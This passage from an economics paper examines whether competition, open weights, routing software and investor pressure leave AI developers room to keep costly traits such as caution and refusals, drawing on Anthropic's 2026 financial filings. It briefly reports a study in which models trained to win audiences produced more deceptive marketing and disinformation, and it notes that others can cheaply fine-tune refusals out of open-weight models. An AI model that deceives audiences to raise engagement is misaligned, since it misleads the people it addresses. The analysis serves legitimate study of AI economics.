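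El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied language models trained to win over an audience. In a simulated market, training that raised sales by 6.3% also raised deceptive marketing by 14%. On simulated social media, a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. This happened even when the models were instructed to stay truthful. By these figures, a developer that didn't train its model this way would give up about 6% of sales and 7% of engagement, which is a modest loss for avoiding so much disinformation.

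But the models were writing advertisements and posts for someone else to use, so honesty would cost the business sending the message before it cost the AI developer. The audiences were also simulated. Kirk and colleagues compared simulated users with the real people they were imitating and found that both groups ranked the four models in nearly the same order overall. However, when the simulated users held their own conversations, they picked the real person's favorite in only 32% of trials, compared with 25% expected by chance. They also gave less weight than real people to whether a chatbot acted like a friend, one of the traits that matter most for engagement.

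### Traits that buyers pay for

Some careful behavior attracts customers and so increases sales. In an experiment in *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026), participants could bid for a label guaranteeing that their data would not leak. Their average bid was close to the theoretical optimum, and people who used the personalized AI bid more than theory predicted. However, the label removed all doubt about leaks, which a real developer can't do.

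Zou's respondents would also pay $6.46 a month to avoid sponsored answers and $2.97 to keep their conversations out of training. They would pay $9.45 to keep human reviewers from seeing tasks that weren't sensitive and $15.24 for highly sensitive ones. At these valuations, a developer that earned less than $6.46 a month per user from sponsored answers would do better to drop them and raise its price.

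Their behavior suggests that these sums should be treated with more caution. More than 80% said they were concerned about how companies used their conversations, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. About 60% didn't know whether their assistant trained on what they wrote, and a developer earns nothing extra from a careful policy that its customers don't know about.

Trust may bring in customers more than it raises the amount they will pay. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey about handing tasks to AI agents, people who trusted AI more had 1.52 times the odds of being willing to pay a monthly fee. Among those willing to pay, trust was not clearly related to the amount. Enthusiasm for AI could explain both the trust and the willingness to pay, so the survey doesn't show that a developer would gain customers by becoming more trustworthy.

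Zou's figures for Claude, Anthropic's assistant, are hard to interpret for the same reason. Among people who ranked both, 59% trusted Claude more than ChatGPT. About 34% of Claude's users had a paid plan, compared with 32% of ChatGPT's and 18% of Gemini's. This could mean that trust is profitable even for a developer with a small market share, or it could reflect other differences between users. Claude's main users had higher incomes than Gemini's, and many people chose Claude for coding, which they might pay for whatever they thought of the company.

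The features that people offered to pay for in these studies all protect the customer. None of the studies measured what buyers would pay for an assistant that refuses to help someone harm others, and the Arena votes suggest that many users would want to pay less for one.

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* also found that the amount people would pay varied with the task. The median was $8.99 a month for help at work but only $2 for mental health and emotional support. A flattering or clinging assistant is likely to appeal most in emotional conversations, so a developer that relies on subscriptions may lose less revenue by making its assistant frank than users' ratings would suggest.

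## Whether commoditization is removing developers' market power

Closed models from the four leading American developers handled 62% of traffic on the OpenRouter marketplace in January 2026 and 23% by July, according to estimates in Taboga's *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). Consumers seem to be moving the other way. *The AI Boom Is Following a Familiar Script*, by the economics consultancy Fideres, puts the combined usage share of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini at about 91% in 2026, up from 85% in 2025.

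The OpenRouter figures look like commoditization, in which buyers come to see rival models as interchangeable and choose on price, while the consumer figures look more like consolidation. The difference matters because developers have less room to choose traits that cost them sales when competing products are more alike or there are more rivals.

### Tokens, dollars and market shares

OpenRouter's traffic is counted in tokens, the words and word fragments that developers charge for. Taboga estimates that it grew from 0.53 trillion tokens a week in January 2025 to 58 trillion in July 2026. Use of the four developers' closed models grew nearly fortyfold, from 0.34 trillion to 13.2 trillion, but their share of traffic fell from about 64% to about 23%. Most of the new traffic went to other models, many of them cheap.

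Token share is also a poor measure of share of spending. In mid-2025, closed models on OpenRouter cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens and open ones $0.23. If those prices still held, with the four developers charging the higher one and all others the lower, the four would have collected about 93% of spending in January 2026 and 71% in July. That drop is much smaller than the fall in their token share, from 62% to 23%. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) finds that concentration among developers on OpenRouter rose by 72% when weighted by dollars, but its data end in April 2026 and so miss the last part of the fall in token share.

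The most optimistic account of competition comes from an interested party, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members are technology and communications firms. CCIA's *Generative AI* (2026), which the consultancy RBB Economics prepared for the association, covers evidence up to October 2026, finds it consistent with effective competition and advises against broad regulation in advance. RBB Economics' *Prompt (market) response* (2025) had already reached similar conclusions for the association, as had an RBB study of the Asia-Pacific region, which the association announced in CCIA's *New Economic Report Finds Dynamic Competition Across the GenAI Stack in APAC* (2026).

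None of this makes the figures wrong, but the association chose which ones to publicize. In its announcement, CCIA (2026) reported that the three largest American developers' share of use on one gateway fell from about 72% to 29% between June 2025 and June 2026, but gave no matching figure for their share of spending. In *Competition at Risk in Generative AI Markets*, Küsters and Kullas (2026) also describe a dramatic increase in open-source model use, but they think competition is at risk, mainly because computing power remains a bottleneck.

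### Entry costs and fast followers

A company has to spend a great deal to train a leading model before it earns anything. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) cites an estimate that spending on computing for the most advanced systems has roughly tripled each year. The cost of any one model is hard to determine. The paper puts the computing for Google's Gemini Ultra at $130 million, whereas an earlier draft, *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2024), gave about $630 million for Gemini, including staff.

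Once trained, a model is fairly cheap to run and can serve many industries, so a large developer has lower average costs than a small one. Korinek and Vipra conclude that these cost advantages may push the market toward concentration. They worry that one developer could come to dominate it, and that large technology companies could use their control of computing and data to favor their own models.

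Korinek and Vipra had to revise their description of the market quickly. In September 2023, they saw GPT-4 as the clear leader, and in April 2024 they saw OpenAI and Google as well ahead of everyone else. By November 2024, 16 laboratories had passed the original GPT-4, and xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. Many observers thought prices barely covered the cost of running the models, and Korinek and Vipra judged the market to be close to Bertrand competition.

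Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, explain why high training costs haven't kept rivals out. A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several. They argue that AI isn't one, because training the world's best model is very expensive but training a model that matches it six months later is cheap. Algorithms keep getting more efficient, and each further gain in capability takes disproportionately more computing, so a developer that stops just short of the frontier avoids most of the cost.

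The main example offered for commoditization is the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Taboga reports that DeepSeek put the cost of training its base model at $5.6 million and the later reinforcement-learning stage at $294,000, compared with an estimated $79 million for GPT-4. DeepSeek's figures leave out earlier research and experiments, and some analysts doubt them. But a follower could put pressure on the leaders even if its costs were higher than those DeepSeek claimed.

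Scale can therefore limit the number of developers at the frontier, while followers limit how long each developer can charge a high price for a frontier model. Suppose a developer spends $600 million on a model that sells well for a year, or $50 million a month. If followers cut that year to six months, the same model costs $100 million a month. In the four-developer market with μ at $4, doubling fixed costs in this way would reduce the largest handicap the developer could carry from $4.76 to $1.48 a month, even if it kept every customer.

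Goldstein and Salib also doubt that a large user base will protect a leading developer. Developers now improve their models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model practices on problems with checkable answers, and this depends more on well-built practice environments than on users' conversations. If so, a cautious developer that loses users won't necessarily train a worse model next time. Taboga at least partly disagrees, and counts users' corrections and signs of satisfaction among the assets that rivals can't easily buy.

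### How long a lead lasts

According to CCIA, the leader on one popular ranking of coding models changed 13 times in 22 months. Demirer and colleagues found that none of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in December 2025 had existed that February, and that Anthropic, Google and xAI each held the largest share of use at some point in the year. But a new top model often comes from the same developer as the one it replaces, so the leading models change faster than the leading developers.

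We can compare these leads with the cost of refusals, because LMArena's leaderboard uses the same kind of votes. A model that is Δ points ahead of another should win a share of votes equal to

1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400))

In November 2024, Korinek and Vipra found that OpenAI's best model was 37 points ahead of Google's, enough to win about 55% of votes between the two. The hypothetical assistant from the last section, which refused 2% of prompts and won 49.2% of votes, would be about 6 points behind an otherwise equal rival. If it refused 10% of prompts, it would be 28 points behind.

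A leader could therefore refuse 2% of prompts and still be well ahead. OpenAI's models had gained 154 points since the original GPT-4, or about eight a month, so the 6-point penalty equaled roughly three weeks of progress. A developer that alternated in first place with its rivals would take the lead a little later and lose it a little earlier. The 28-point penalty, equal to three and a half months of progress, would be a bigger problem if each lead lasted only seven weeks.

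These are votes on single answers, and progress in later years may be faster or slower than in 2023 and 2024. The comparison also assumes that a cautious developer improves as fast as the others.

### How readily customers leave

*Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) studied card payments by 174 million American consumers. In April 2026, 2.9% of them paid for at least one of the four major AI services, with 2.4% paying OpenAI and 0.5% paying Anthropic. OpenAI therefore reached more than four fifths of paying consumers, which looks like a lot of market power.

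But only 20% to 45% of a provider's customers were still paying it a year later. If they left at a steady rate, half would be gone within about five to ten months. Some probably moved to a free plan instead of a rival, but Egan and colleagues also found that switching rose around major releases. Their model of demand suggests that consumers are very sensitive to price, differ much more in how much they value AI in general than in how much they value a particular provider, and increasingly treat the services as substitutes.

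If they are right, μ is low and falling for consumer subscriptions, and OpenAI's large share is fragile. In the logit model, OpenAI's 4.8 to 1 lead over Anthropic in customers corresponds to an advantage of μ·ln(4.8) a month. That is about $6.30 at a μ of $4 but only $1.57 at a μ of $1, and a handicap of the same size would cancel it. Real customers wouldn't follow the model so closely, since many have probably never considered Claude. OpenAI also has more to lose here than Anthropic, because consumer subscriptions brought in about 60% of its revenue at the start of 2026, compared with about 20% of Anthropic's.

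The evidence on business customers is harder to read. CCIA reports that 78% of companies use at least two families of models and 59% use at least three. In *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, however, only 35.8% of applications on OpenRouter used two or more models in the latest month. Demirer and colleagues found that even among firms that used several, most sent more than 90% of their use to one. (One of these researchers works at Amazon and two at Microsoft, and both companies sell access to models.)

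The figures are compatible if a company runs several applications and chooses one model for each. Such a company already has a contract with another supplier, so it can leave quickly. It can also give the second supplier only the work that the first refuses. A developer then loses the tasks it refuses but not the whole account.

The low price elasticities found in studies are weak evidence that customers care little about price. Demirer and colleagues' estimate of just above one came mainly from price differences between companies hosting the same open-weight model, so it is a poor guide to how readily buyers would leave one developer for another. *State of AI* (2026), a study carried out with OpenRouter, finds that a 10% lower price is associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. But it compares different models, and the cheaper ones are often worse, so this pattern could appear even if buyers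 were quite sensitive to price.

### From open weights to lower prices

Open-weight models limit what developers of closed models can charge. Anyone with enough hardware can host an open model, so its price can't stay far above the cost of renting that hardware. Demirer and colleagues counted 90 companies hosting models on OpenRouter by December 2025, and each of the 14 most widely available open models had at least ten hosts.

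Suppose a month's use of an open-weight model costs $2, and a closed model is worth $12 more to a typical customer because it is better and comes with support. The closed model's developer can charge up to $14. If the model costs $4 to serve, the markup is at most $10, or $8 if the developer adds a trait that makes the model worth $2 less to the customer. If the open-weight model improves until the closed model is worth only $3 more, the developer can charge at most $5, for a markup of $1. With the same trait, it could charge only $3, which is less than it costs to serve the customer.

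In 2025 this limit was still weak. Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost about 87% to 90% less than closed models with the same benchmark scores, yet open models had only about a quarter of OpenRouter's traffic that December. Customers either valued something the benchmarks didn't measure or distrusted the open models.

Open models then got closer to the best closed ones. On July 16, 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3, which it planned to make open-weight. Taboga reports that it came third on a widely used index of model performance. The previous best open-weight model had been about five points behind the best closed one. *AI Model Prices Are Falling At The Worst Moment*, an article in the newsletter Big Technology, lists Kimi K3, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Grok 4.5 as cheap rivals to the leading models that appeared within eight days that month.

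The table gives prices per million tokens that July, along with the cost of running one standard set of tests, as collected by Taboga.

| Model | Input price | Output price | Cost of the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $10.00 | $50.00 | $5,631 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $5.00 | $25.00 | $3,753 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $5.00 | $30.00 | $3,443 |
| Kimi K3 | $3.00 | $15.00 | $2,437 |
| GLM-5.2 | $1.40 | $4.40 | $712 |
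| Grok 4.5 | $2.00 | $6.00 | $640 |

Kimi K3's output tokens cost half as much as GPT-5.6 Sol's, but the model used more of them, so it was only 29% cheaper on the tests. It was also the slowest of the six models. The low prices of Grok 4.5 and GLM-5.2 probably put more pressure on the leaders in routine work, where customers don't need the best model.

Prices have fallen much faster for a fixed level of performance than for the best available model. By CCIA's figures, a million tokens from a model as good as GPT-4 cost about $20 in late 2022 and $0.40 three years later. (The starting date must be slightly wrong, since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023.) Demirer and colleagues tracked the cheapest model at each performance level and found that prices fell a thousandfold in two years. The most expensive tokens fell in price much less. In January 2025, OpenAI's o1-preview cost $15 per million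 input tokens and $60 per million output tokens. Eighteen months later, Claude Fable 5 cost $10 and $50, a third less for input and a sixth less for output.

Demirer and colleagues also found that closed models usually kept their launch price, and that new versions often started at about the same price as the old ones. These findings don't establish what happened to markups, because developers' costs of serving a model have presumably fallen too. A markup could have grown while the price stayed the same, or stayed the same despite a sharp price cut.

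### Software that chooses the model

Customers can split their work between models. Semafor reported in June 2026 that Anthropic's Fable cost roughly 50 times as much per token as DeepSeek's V4, and that some customers saved up to 95% by using top models only for complex tasks. At that price difference, a customer would have to move about 97% of its tokens to the cheaper model to save that much. Frontier developers could therefore lose all but the hardest few percent of a customer's work.

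Routing software can make this choice automatically, sending each request to the cheapest model that can handle it. This makes it easier for developers to keep traits that affect few requests, such as narrow refusals, and harder to keep traits that raise the price of every answer, even slightly. Suppose two equally good models each cost $1 per thousand requests. If one refuses 2% of requests, the router can send just those to the other, so the developer would lose very little. But if the developer raises the price to $1.02 to pay for a safety check on every answer, a router that always picks the cheaper model will send that model no requests.

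Real routers aren't this precise. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (He, Wen et al., 2026) compared companies that host the same open-weight models and found large differences in quality, speed and reliability. Higher-priced hosts were consistently faster, but price didn't reliably predict quality. One host's version worked almost normally on knowledge questions but failed badly on multi-step reasoning. The paper proposes testing every host and then choosing the cheapest one that works as well as the others.

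A careful router like this would avoid bad hosts, but it would select only for traits its owner tests. A company that measures accuracy and speed has no reason to pay extra for a model that resists misuse by strangers, unless it expects to be blamed for the misuse.

### The same model without the trait

Open weights also let other people remove a trait. Someone who downloads a developer's weights can fine-tune them to make a more permissive model, whereas an ordinary rival must first match the developer's model. Korinek and Vipra note that fine-tuning costs much less than the original training. Meta's license for its Llama models, for example, lets almost anyone alter them, except companies with more than 700 million monthly users.

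The altered copy and the original may then differ in little except the trait, so μ between them is close to zero. A customer who minds the trait even slightly will prefer the copy at the same price, and the company offering the copy doesn't have to recover the cost of training the model. Competition over that one trait then works as it does in Bertrand's market, and the original developer can't prevent this, however committed it is to the trait. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scored lowest on the Hermes 4 developers' refusal test as released, but OpenAI can't ensure that altered copies refuse as much.

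Some traits come from how a model is hosted, not from its weights. A developer that runs its own model can watch for suspicious patterns of use, check who its customers are and close accounts. The developer loses these safeguards when someone else hosts the model.

A developer that keeps its weights closed faces a weaker version of the same threat, because the altered copies come from models that are some months behind its own. We can guess from the leaderboard how much this lead protects it. At eight points a month, a six-month lead is worth 48 points. An assistant would have to refuse about 17% of prompts to lose as many votes as that lead gains. Most users of a cautious assistant will see far fewer refusals. But the security researchers in the last section, who were refused 40% of the time, would do better with the older, altered model, which would probably also be cheaper.

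Rivals can also copy a closed model by distillation, which means asking it many questions and training their own model on the answers. They can leave the refusals out of the training data. Taboga recounts that in February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese developers Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect about 16 million exchanges with Claude. The claims are contested, and Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied that it trained Kimi K3 on such data.

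Taboga doubts that this kind of copying works well for long tasks. If a copy has a small chance ε of departing from the original at each step, the chance that it does so at least once in T steps is

1 − (1 − ε)^T

If ε, the chance of a mistake at each step, is 1%, the chance of at least one mistake is about 10% in a task of ten steps and 63% in one of a hundred. A copy trained only on the original's answers hasn't learned how to recover from its own mistakes. Rivals may therefore take longer to copy a developer's agents, which work through long tasks, than its chatbots. But Kimi K3 did particularly well on tests of long office tasks, so this protection may already be weak.

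### Escaping into products

In *Up the Stack*, Narayanan and Kapur accept most of the case for commoditization. They consider models largely undifferentiated and switching costs low, and expect competition to push the price of running a model toward its marginal cost. But they think developers can avoid this by selling products that customers find hard to leave.

Their argument rests partly on the history of railroads, electricity, telecommunications, cloud computing, chip manufacturing and airlines, where they found that the companies that built the infrastructure rarely kept much of the value it created. Telecommunications capacity grew 186,000-fold in seven years around the end of the 1990s, prices crashed, and investors lost roughly $2 trillion. Airlines typically earn net margins of 2% to 4%. By contrast, companies that sell software to businesses have had gross margins of 75% or more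 for decades, because another copy costs nothing, the product stays useful for years and customers find it hard to switch.

Cloud computing and the chipmaker TSMC are the exceptions among the infrastructure businesses. Cloud companies charged customers to move their data out and signed them up to long spending commitments, while TSMC had a near-monopoly in the most advanced chips. Narayanan and Kapur expect AI developers to follow the cloud companies by building their models into customers' everyday work.

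Switching costs could give developers more freedom to choose traits that cost them sales. Suppose changing suppliers would cost a company $240 per employee, or $10 a month over two years. The company will tolerate a trait that makes the product worth up to $10 a month less per employee, even if a rival sells an otherwise identical product without that trait at the same price. The manager who signs the contract also may not be the person whose requests the AI refuses.

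But if the developer uses this room to raise its price by $10, it has none left for caution. Narayanan and Kapur expect developers to need customers' switching costs to recover the $4 trillion to $8 trillion that the industry is projected to invest in infrastructure by the early 2030s. A developer under that pressure will probably use most of its room to raise its price.

Switching costs also don't protect a developer while it is trying to win a customer. A buyer who hasn't chosen yet can compare a cautious product with a permissive one, and rivals will offer good terms to win an account they expect to keep for years. In a young market, most of the customers worth having may be new. Lock-in also protects a developer that drops a trait as well as it protects one that keeps it. A hospital that chose a supplier for its caution would find it expensive to leave if the supplier later became less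 careful.

Developers have begun moving into products, but it is unclear how well this works. Big Technology reports that within a year Anthropic went from selling mostly direct access to its models to selling a mix of access and its own products. CCIA says startups took about 63% of AI application revenue in 2025, up from 36% in 2024. This suggests that developers face plenty of competition in products too, although the startups may include OpenAI and Anthropic.

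Taboga lists several things that make it hard to leave a developer, including conversation histories, connections to other software and tests written for a particular model. He cites the high prices customers paid for closed models on OpenRouter in 2025 as evidence that these obstacles matter. But he also says switching is relatively easy on OpenRouter, so those prices are stronger evidence that customers thought the closed models were better or more reliable. Customers can also decide to switch despite the obstacles if they would save enough money. A startup called Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

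Investors seem to think that products offer some protection against commoditization. Between July 15 and 17, 2026, around the release of Kimi K3, shares in the Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax fell by 35% and 17%. Futures linked to OpenAI and Anthropic fell by only 5% and 2%, and shares in Alibaba, which has many other businesses, fell by less than 1%. Taboga warns that other news also moved prices that week and that the futures trade on cryptocurrency exchanges, so these differences are suggestive at best. Moonshot's experience also suggests that products offer some protection. It had to pause new subscriptions within days because it couldn't serve everyone who wanted Kimi K3.

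### Hard tasks, withheld models and cautious customers

Developers may also keep some market power in the models themselves. *State of AI* concludes that closed models are used for high-value tasks and open models for cheap, high-volume work. Demirer and colleagues found that programmers chose models much closer to the frontier than translators did. They also found that new versions of Anthropic's Sonnet mostly replaced older versions of Sonnet and had little effect on the use of other developers' models. Anthropic's customers apparently saw something in its models that rivals didn't offer.

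Charging a premium for hard tasks helps a developer keep a trait only if the trait doesn't interfere with those tasks. A developer can safely refuse to flatter a programmer who pays for the best code. Refusing advanced work in computer security or biology is riskier, since customers who need that work may be among those who pay most for a frontier model.

A developer can make its lead last longer by making its models harder for rivals to copy. Taboga notes that developers already hide or summarize the reasoning their models produce before an answer, which makes distillation harder without making ordinary use more expensive. A developer could go further and keep its best model for its own products, so that nobody else could query it directly. But it would give up the revenue from selling access to that model, and followers that improve without copying would still catch up.

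The trait itself may set a product apart. Taboga lists caution, initiative and willingness to make assumptions among the differences that make equally capable models imperfect substitutes. He also notes that banks, hospitals and public bodies need suppliers that can document how they handle data and accept liability. Moonshot admitted that Kimi K3 could be too proactive when a request was ambiguous and make unexpected decisions for the user. A business that lets an agent handle its accounts might well pay more for one that checks with the user before acting on an unclear request.

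A trait can be profitable even if it makes the average customer worse off. In the four-developer market with μ at $2, a $2 handicap borne by every customer was enough to put a developer out of business. Now suppose that one customer in five values the trait at $5 a month, while the other four each lose $2. The average customer is 60 cents worse off. But if its rivals' prices don't change, the developer can raise its own by about $1.40 and sell mainly to the customers who like the trait. Its gross profit per potential customer then rises from $0.67 to $0.73, even though its share falls from 25% to about 18%.

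A developer can charge extra for a cautious model only while no rival offers one to the same customers. Developers already sell several models at different prices, and a rival could add a cautious one without changing the rest. More people would then use a cautious model, but the first developer would lose its premium.

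## Who pays: profits, investors and parent companies

A developer that can charge far more than it costs to serve a customer may still have nothing to spend on caution, because the markup is needed for other expenses and for investors. Suppose it sells a subscription for $20 a month that costs $5 to supply, which gives a Lerner index of 0.75. With 20 million customers, the markup comes to $300 million a month. The developer spends $170 million on training its next model, $80 million on staff and research, and $30 million on data-center capacity it has reserved but isn't yet using. Investors need the remaining $20 million, or they will put their money elsewhere.

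A trait that cost this developer $1 a month per customer would cost about $20 million a month in total. To keep it, the managers would have to train a smaller model, disappoint the investors, cut salaries or find someone else to pay. Some of the $80 million may go on generous pay and pleasant offices, but managers would have to give up some of those benefits to spend that money on caution.

### Profits and the claims on them

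Anthropic had to publish its accounts before it listed its shares on the Nasdaq in November 2026. The revenue and operating results below come from Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). The adjusted margins, which exclude costs such as share-based pay, come from CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026).

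| Anthropic, 2026 | April to June | July to September |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.56 billion | $16.96 billion |
| Operating result | $0.97 billion profit | $0.57 billion loss |
| Operating margin | 8% | −3% |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% |

Anthropic's revenue grew by $5.4 billion in one quarter while its operating result worsened by $1.5 billion. The company attributed the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of computing rented at short notice, which costs much more than computing under its long contracts, and to $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations. Its net loss for the first nine months of the year was far larger, at $104 billion, but about $94 billion of that came from changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments as the company's valuation rose. The net loss is therefore a poor guide to how much money the company has to spend.

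OpenAI has not published comparable accounts. Press reports based on unnamed sources put its annualized revenue near $70 billion, but Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*, relays a later Financial Times figure closer to $50 billion. Annualized revenue is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve, and Patience warns that developers don't all count it the same way. Neither figure shows OpenAI's profit margin or losses. Microsoft took a $3.1 billion charge for its share of OpenAI's losses in the quarter to September 2025. It owned between a quarter and a third of OpenAI, so OpenAI's total loss that quarter was probably $9 billion to $12 billion, though some of it may not have been cash. Better figures may not be available until OpenAI's own stock market listing, which Ekonomist's *Yapay zeka devi halka arz öncesi güncel finansal tablolarını açıkladı* (2026) expects in 2027.

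A profitable developer might not spend its surplus on caution. Michael Jensen, in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* (1986), defined free cash flow as the cash left over once a firm has paid for every project that should earn more than its cost of capital. Shareholders want this money back, but managers prefer to keep it because running a bigger company brings them more power and pay. Jensen's main example was the American oil industry after the price rises of the 1970s. The companies had plenty of cash and too much capacity, but they kept exploring for oil at a loss and bought businesses they knew little about. Mobil acquired the owner of a department-store chain, and Exxon acquired a maker of office equipment.

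By Jensen's definition, a developer can have billions in the bank and no free cash flow. If its managers believe that every additional data center will pay for itself, they will see no surplus, and they will weigh the cost of a trait against spending the same money on another data center.

Jensen recommended debt because managers can't spend money that they owe to lenders. Anthropic has only $6.2 billion of debt, according to CNN Chile, but it has signed about $895.4 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing. About $447.5 billion is due before the end of 2030, an average of roughly $105 billion a year. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, multiplied by four, is $68 billion. These contracts bind its managers much as debt would, but Anthropic has to grow to pay for its computing, whereas Jensen wanted debt to stop companies from growing too much.

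Cloud agreements also affect how much a developer loses from a trait that puts customers off. If a $20 subscription takes $10 of computing to supply, a developer that loses a customer normally loses $10 a month. But most of Anthropic's cloud agreements can't be cancelled, as the commentator thezvi points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, and the company must pay for some of them whether or not it uses the capacity. If demand fell and the chips stood idle, each lost customer would cost the full $20. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was instead short of capacity, so losing customers would have cost it less, because it could have rented less of the expensive kind. A trait that puts customers off therefore reduces a developer's profit less during a boom than during a slump, when the developer also has the least money.

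### What investors pay for

In the four-developer market with μ at $2, a $2 handicap left a developer about 20 cents a month short of its fixed costs for each potential customer. In a market of 100 million people, the shortfall is about $20 million a month, so $1 billion from investors would cover it for four years. If the market doubled in that time and total fixed costs stayed the same, the fixed cost per potential customer would fall from 50 to 25 cents a month and the developer could support itself. If rival products became more alike instead and μ fell to $1, gross profit would drop to about 6 cents per potential customer and the investors would probably lose their money.

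Anthropic's investors have put in far more than this. The company had raised $141.1 billion by the end of September and still held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments. The listing then raised $81.3 billion, and six companies bought another $26 billion of shares privately, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Excluding the part that went to existing shareholders, Anthropic would have about $237 billion, minus whatever it has spent since September.

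The hypothetical assistant described earlier refused 2% of prompts and lost 2.4% of its customers. Losing 2.4% of its third-quarter revenue would cost Anthropic about $400 million, or $1.6 billion over a year, which is less than 1% of $237 billion. Anthropic could afford a trait like this for a long time, unless the lost sales also made it harder to meet the much larger commitments it has signed.

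Many of the investors are also suppliers. The six companies in the private sale were AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, all of which make chips or sell computing. Amazon and Google each held more than $100 billion of Anthropic's shares at the listing price, and Anthropic has committed to spend about $121.3 billion on Google's cloud. A supplier may accept low profits at a developer for years because it earns money on the computing the developer buys. But it has less reason to accept a trait that reduces use of the model, since its shares would lose value and it would sell less computing.

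A listing brings in investors who can sell their shares at any time. To raise another $10 billion at the listing price of $83 a share, Anthropic would have to issue about 120 million shares, or 0.9% of the total. At half that price, it would have to issue about 241 million, or 1.8%. So even a steep fall in the share price would not cut off its funding.

A falling share price may affect the staff sooner. Many employees own shares, and non-founders could sell up to 10% of theirs from the first day of trading. A researcher deciding whether a model is ready for release can now check how the share price responded to a delay and work out how much money she lost. If this makes employees care more about profit, they may become less willing to defend a trait that costs sales, even without an order to drop it.

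Before the listing, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that Anthropic's legal duty to consider the public benefit might lead some investors to pay less for the shares. The shares opened at $111.50, 34% above the listing price, so any discount was too small to prevent a record sale. But investors had not yet seen Anthropic give up much revenue to fulfill that duty.

Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that it might need to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense", as The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) reports. It also wrote that it could not guarantee that it would achieve its stated purpose, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). Companies list almost every conceivable problem in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves against lawsuits,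 so these warnings are weak evidence of what Anthropic's managers intend to do.

Thezvi thinks the filing understates how much Anthropic would pay for safety, to make it sound like a normal company. On the day of the listing, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was firmer, promising to take as long as necessary to train and release models and adding, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure." Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* also quotes him as saying that the new money strengthens the company's resolve. The money makes the promise easier to afford, but public shareholders have no way to enforce it.

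### Models paid for by another business

Google and Meta can fund AI models with money from their other businesses, so their models don't have to break even. Patience reports that in October 2026 Meta released Muse Wonder, a closed frontier model, and then published the weights of another, Muse Spark Open. Meta earns nothing directly from either model and has no cloud business or corporate sales force to sell them.

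In 2024 Meta made a profit of about $62 billion on revenue of about $165 billion, nearly all of it from advertising, even though Reality Labs, its virtual-reality division, lost almost $18 billion. Mark Zuckerberg, who controls a majority of the shareholder votes, kept funding the division. He could support an unpopular refusal policy in the same way.

A parent company judges a trait partly by its effect on the rest of the business. One percent of Meta's advertising revenue in 2024 was about $1.6 billion. If an assistant that encouraged people to keep talking raised that revenue by 1%, making it less engaging would cost Meta about $1.6 billion a year, even though the assistant itself earns nothing. If a permissive assistant embarrassed Meta and drove away 1% of its advertising, strict refusals would save the same amount. A parent funded by advertising may therefore be stricter than an independent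 developer about answers that make headlines, and less willing to let conversations end.

Google has more ways to earn money from AI. Its new agent for office work routes each job to either Gemini or Anthropic's Claude, and Google owns part of Anthropic and sells it computing. If Gemini lost users because it was too cautious, Google could recover some of the money when they moved to Claude. This gives Gemini's developers some protection, but it also gives Google's head office less reason to keep funding Gemini if Claude does the same job better. Williamson played down managers' freedom because of this kind of head-office control.

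A parent company that subsidizes its own model can also leave other developers less room to choose traits that cost them sales. Meta can afford to give a model away because advertising pays for it, while an independent developer has to recover its training costs from customers who could use Meta's model instead.

### Who can insist on caution

Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, a legal form for companies that pursue a public purpose alongside profit. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that this legal form requires the company's directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

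Public benefit corporation status gives directors a legal defense if they turn down profit for the sake of caution. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), cites the sale of Twitter as a contrast. Elon Musk offered so much that Twitter's directors would have breached their duty by refusing, even if they had thought he was the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed that concern against the price.

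The duty doesn't force them to choose caution. Under Delaware law only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing, so a member of the public harmed by a careless release can't sue under this rule. In a listed company, the shareholders who sue must hold at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. The public benefit corporations already on the stock market, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker, are all much smaller, so they offer little guidance. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that the real test would come when the public benefit became costly.

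Anthropic has added two further controls. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of five trustees with no financial stake in the company, elects four of the seven directors. The seven founders jointly hold one share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining three directors. Neither the Trust's share nor the founders' share carries any right to profits.

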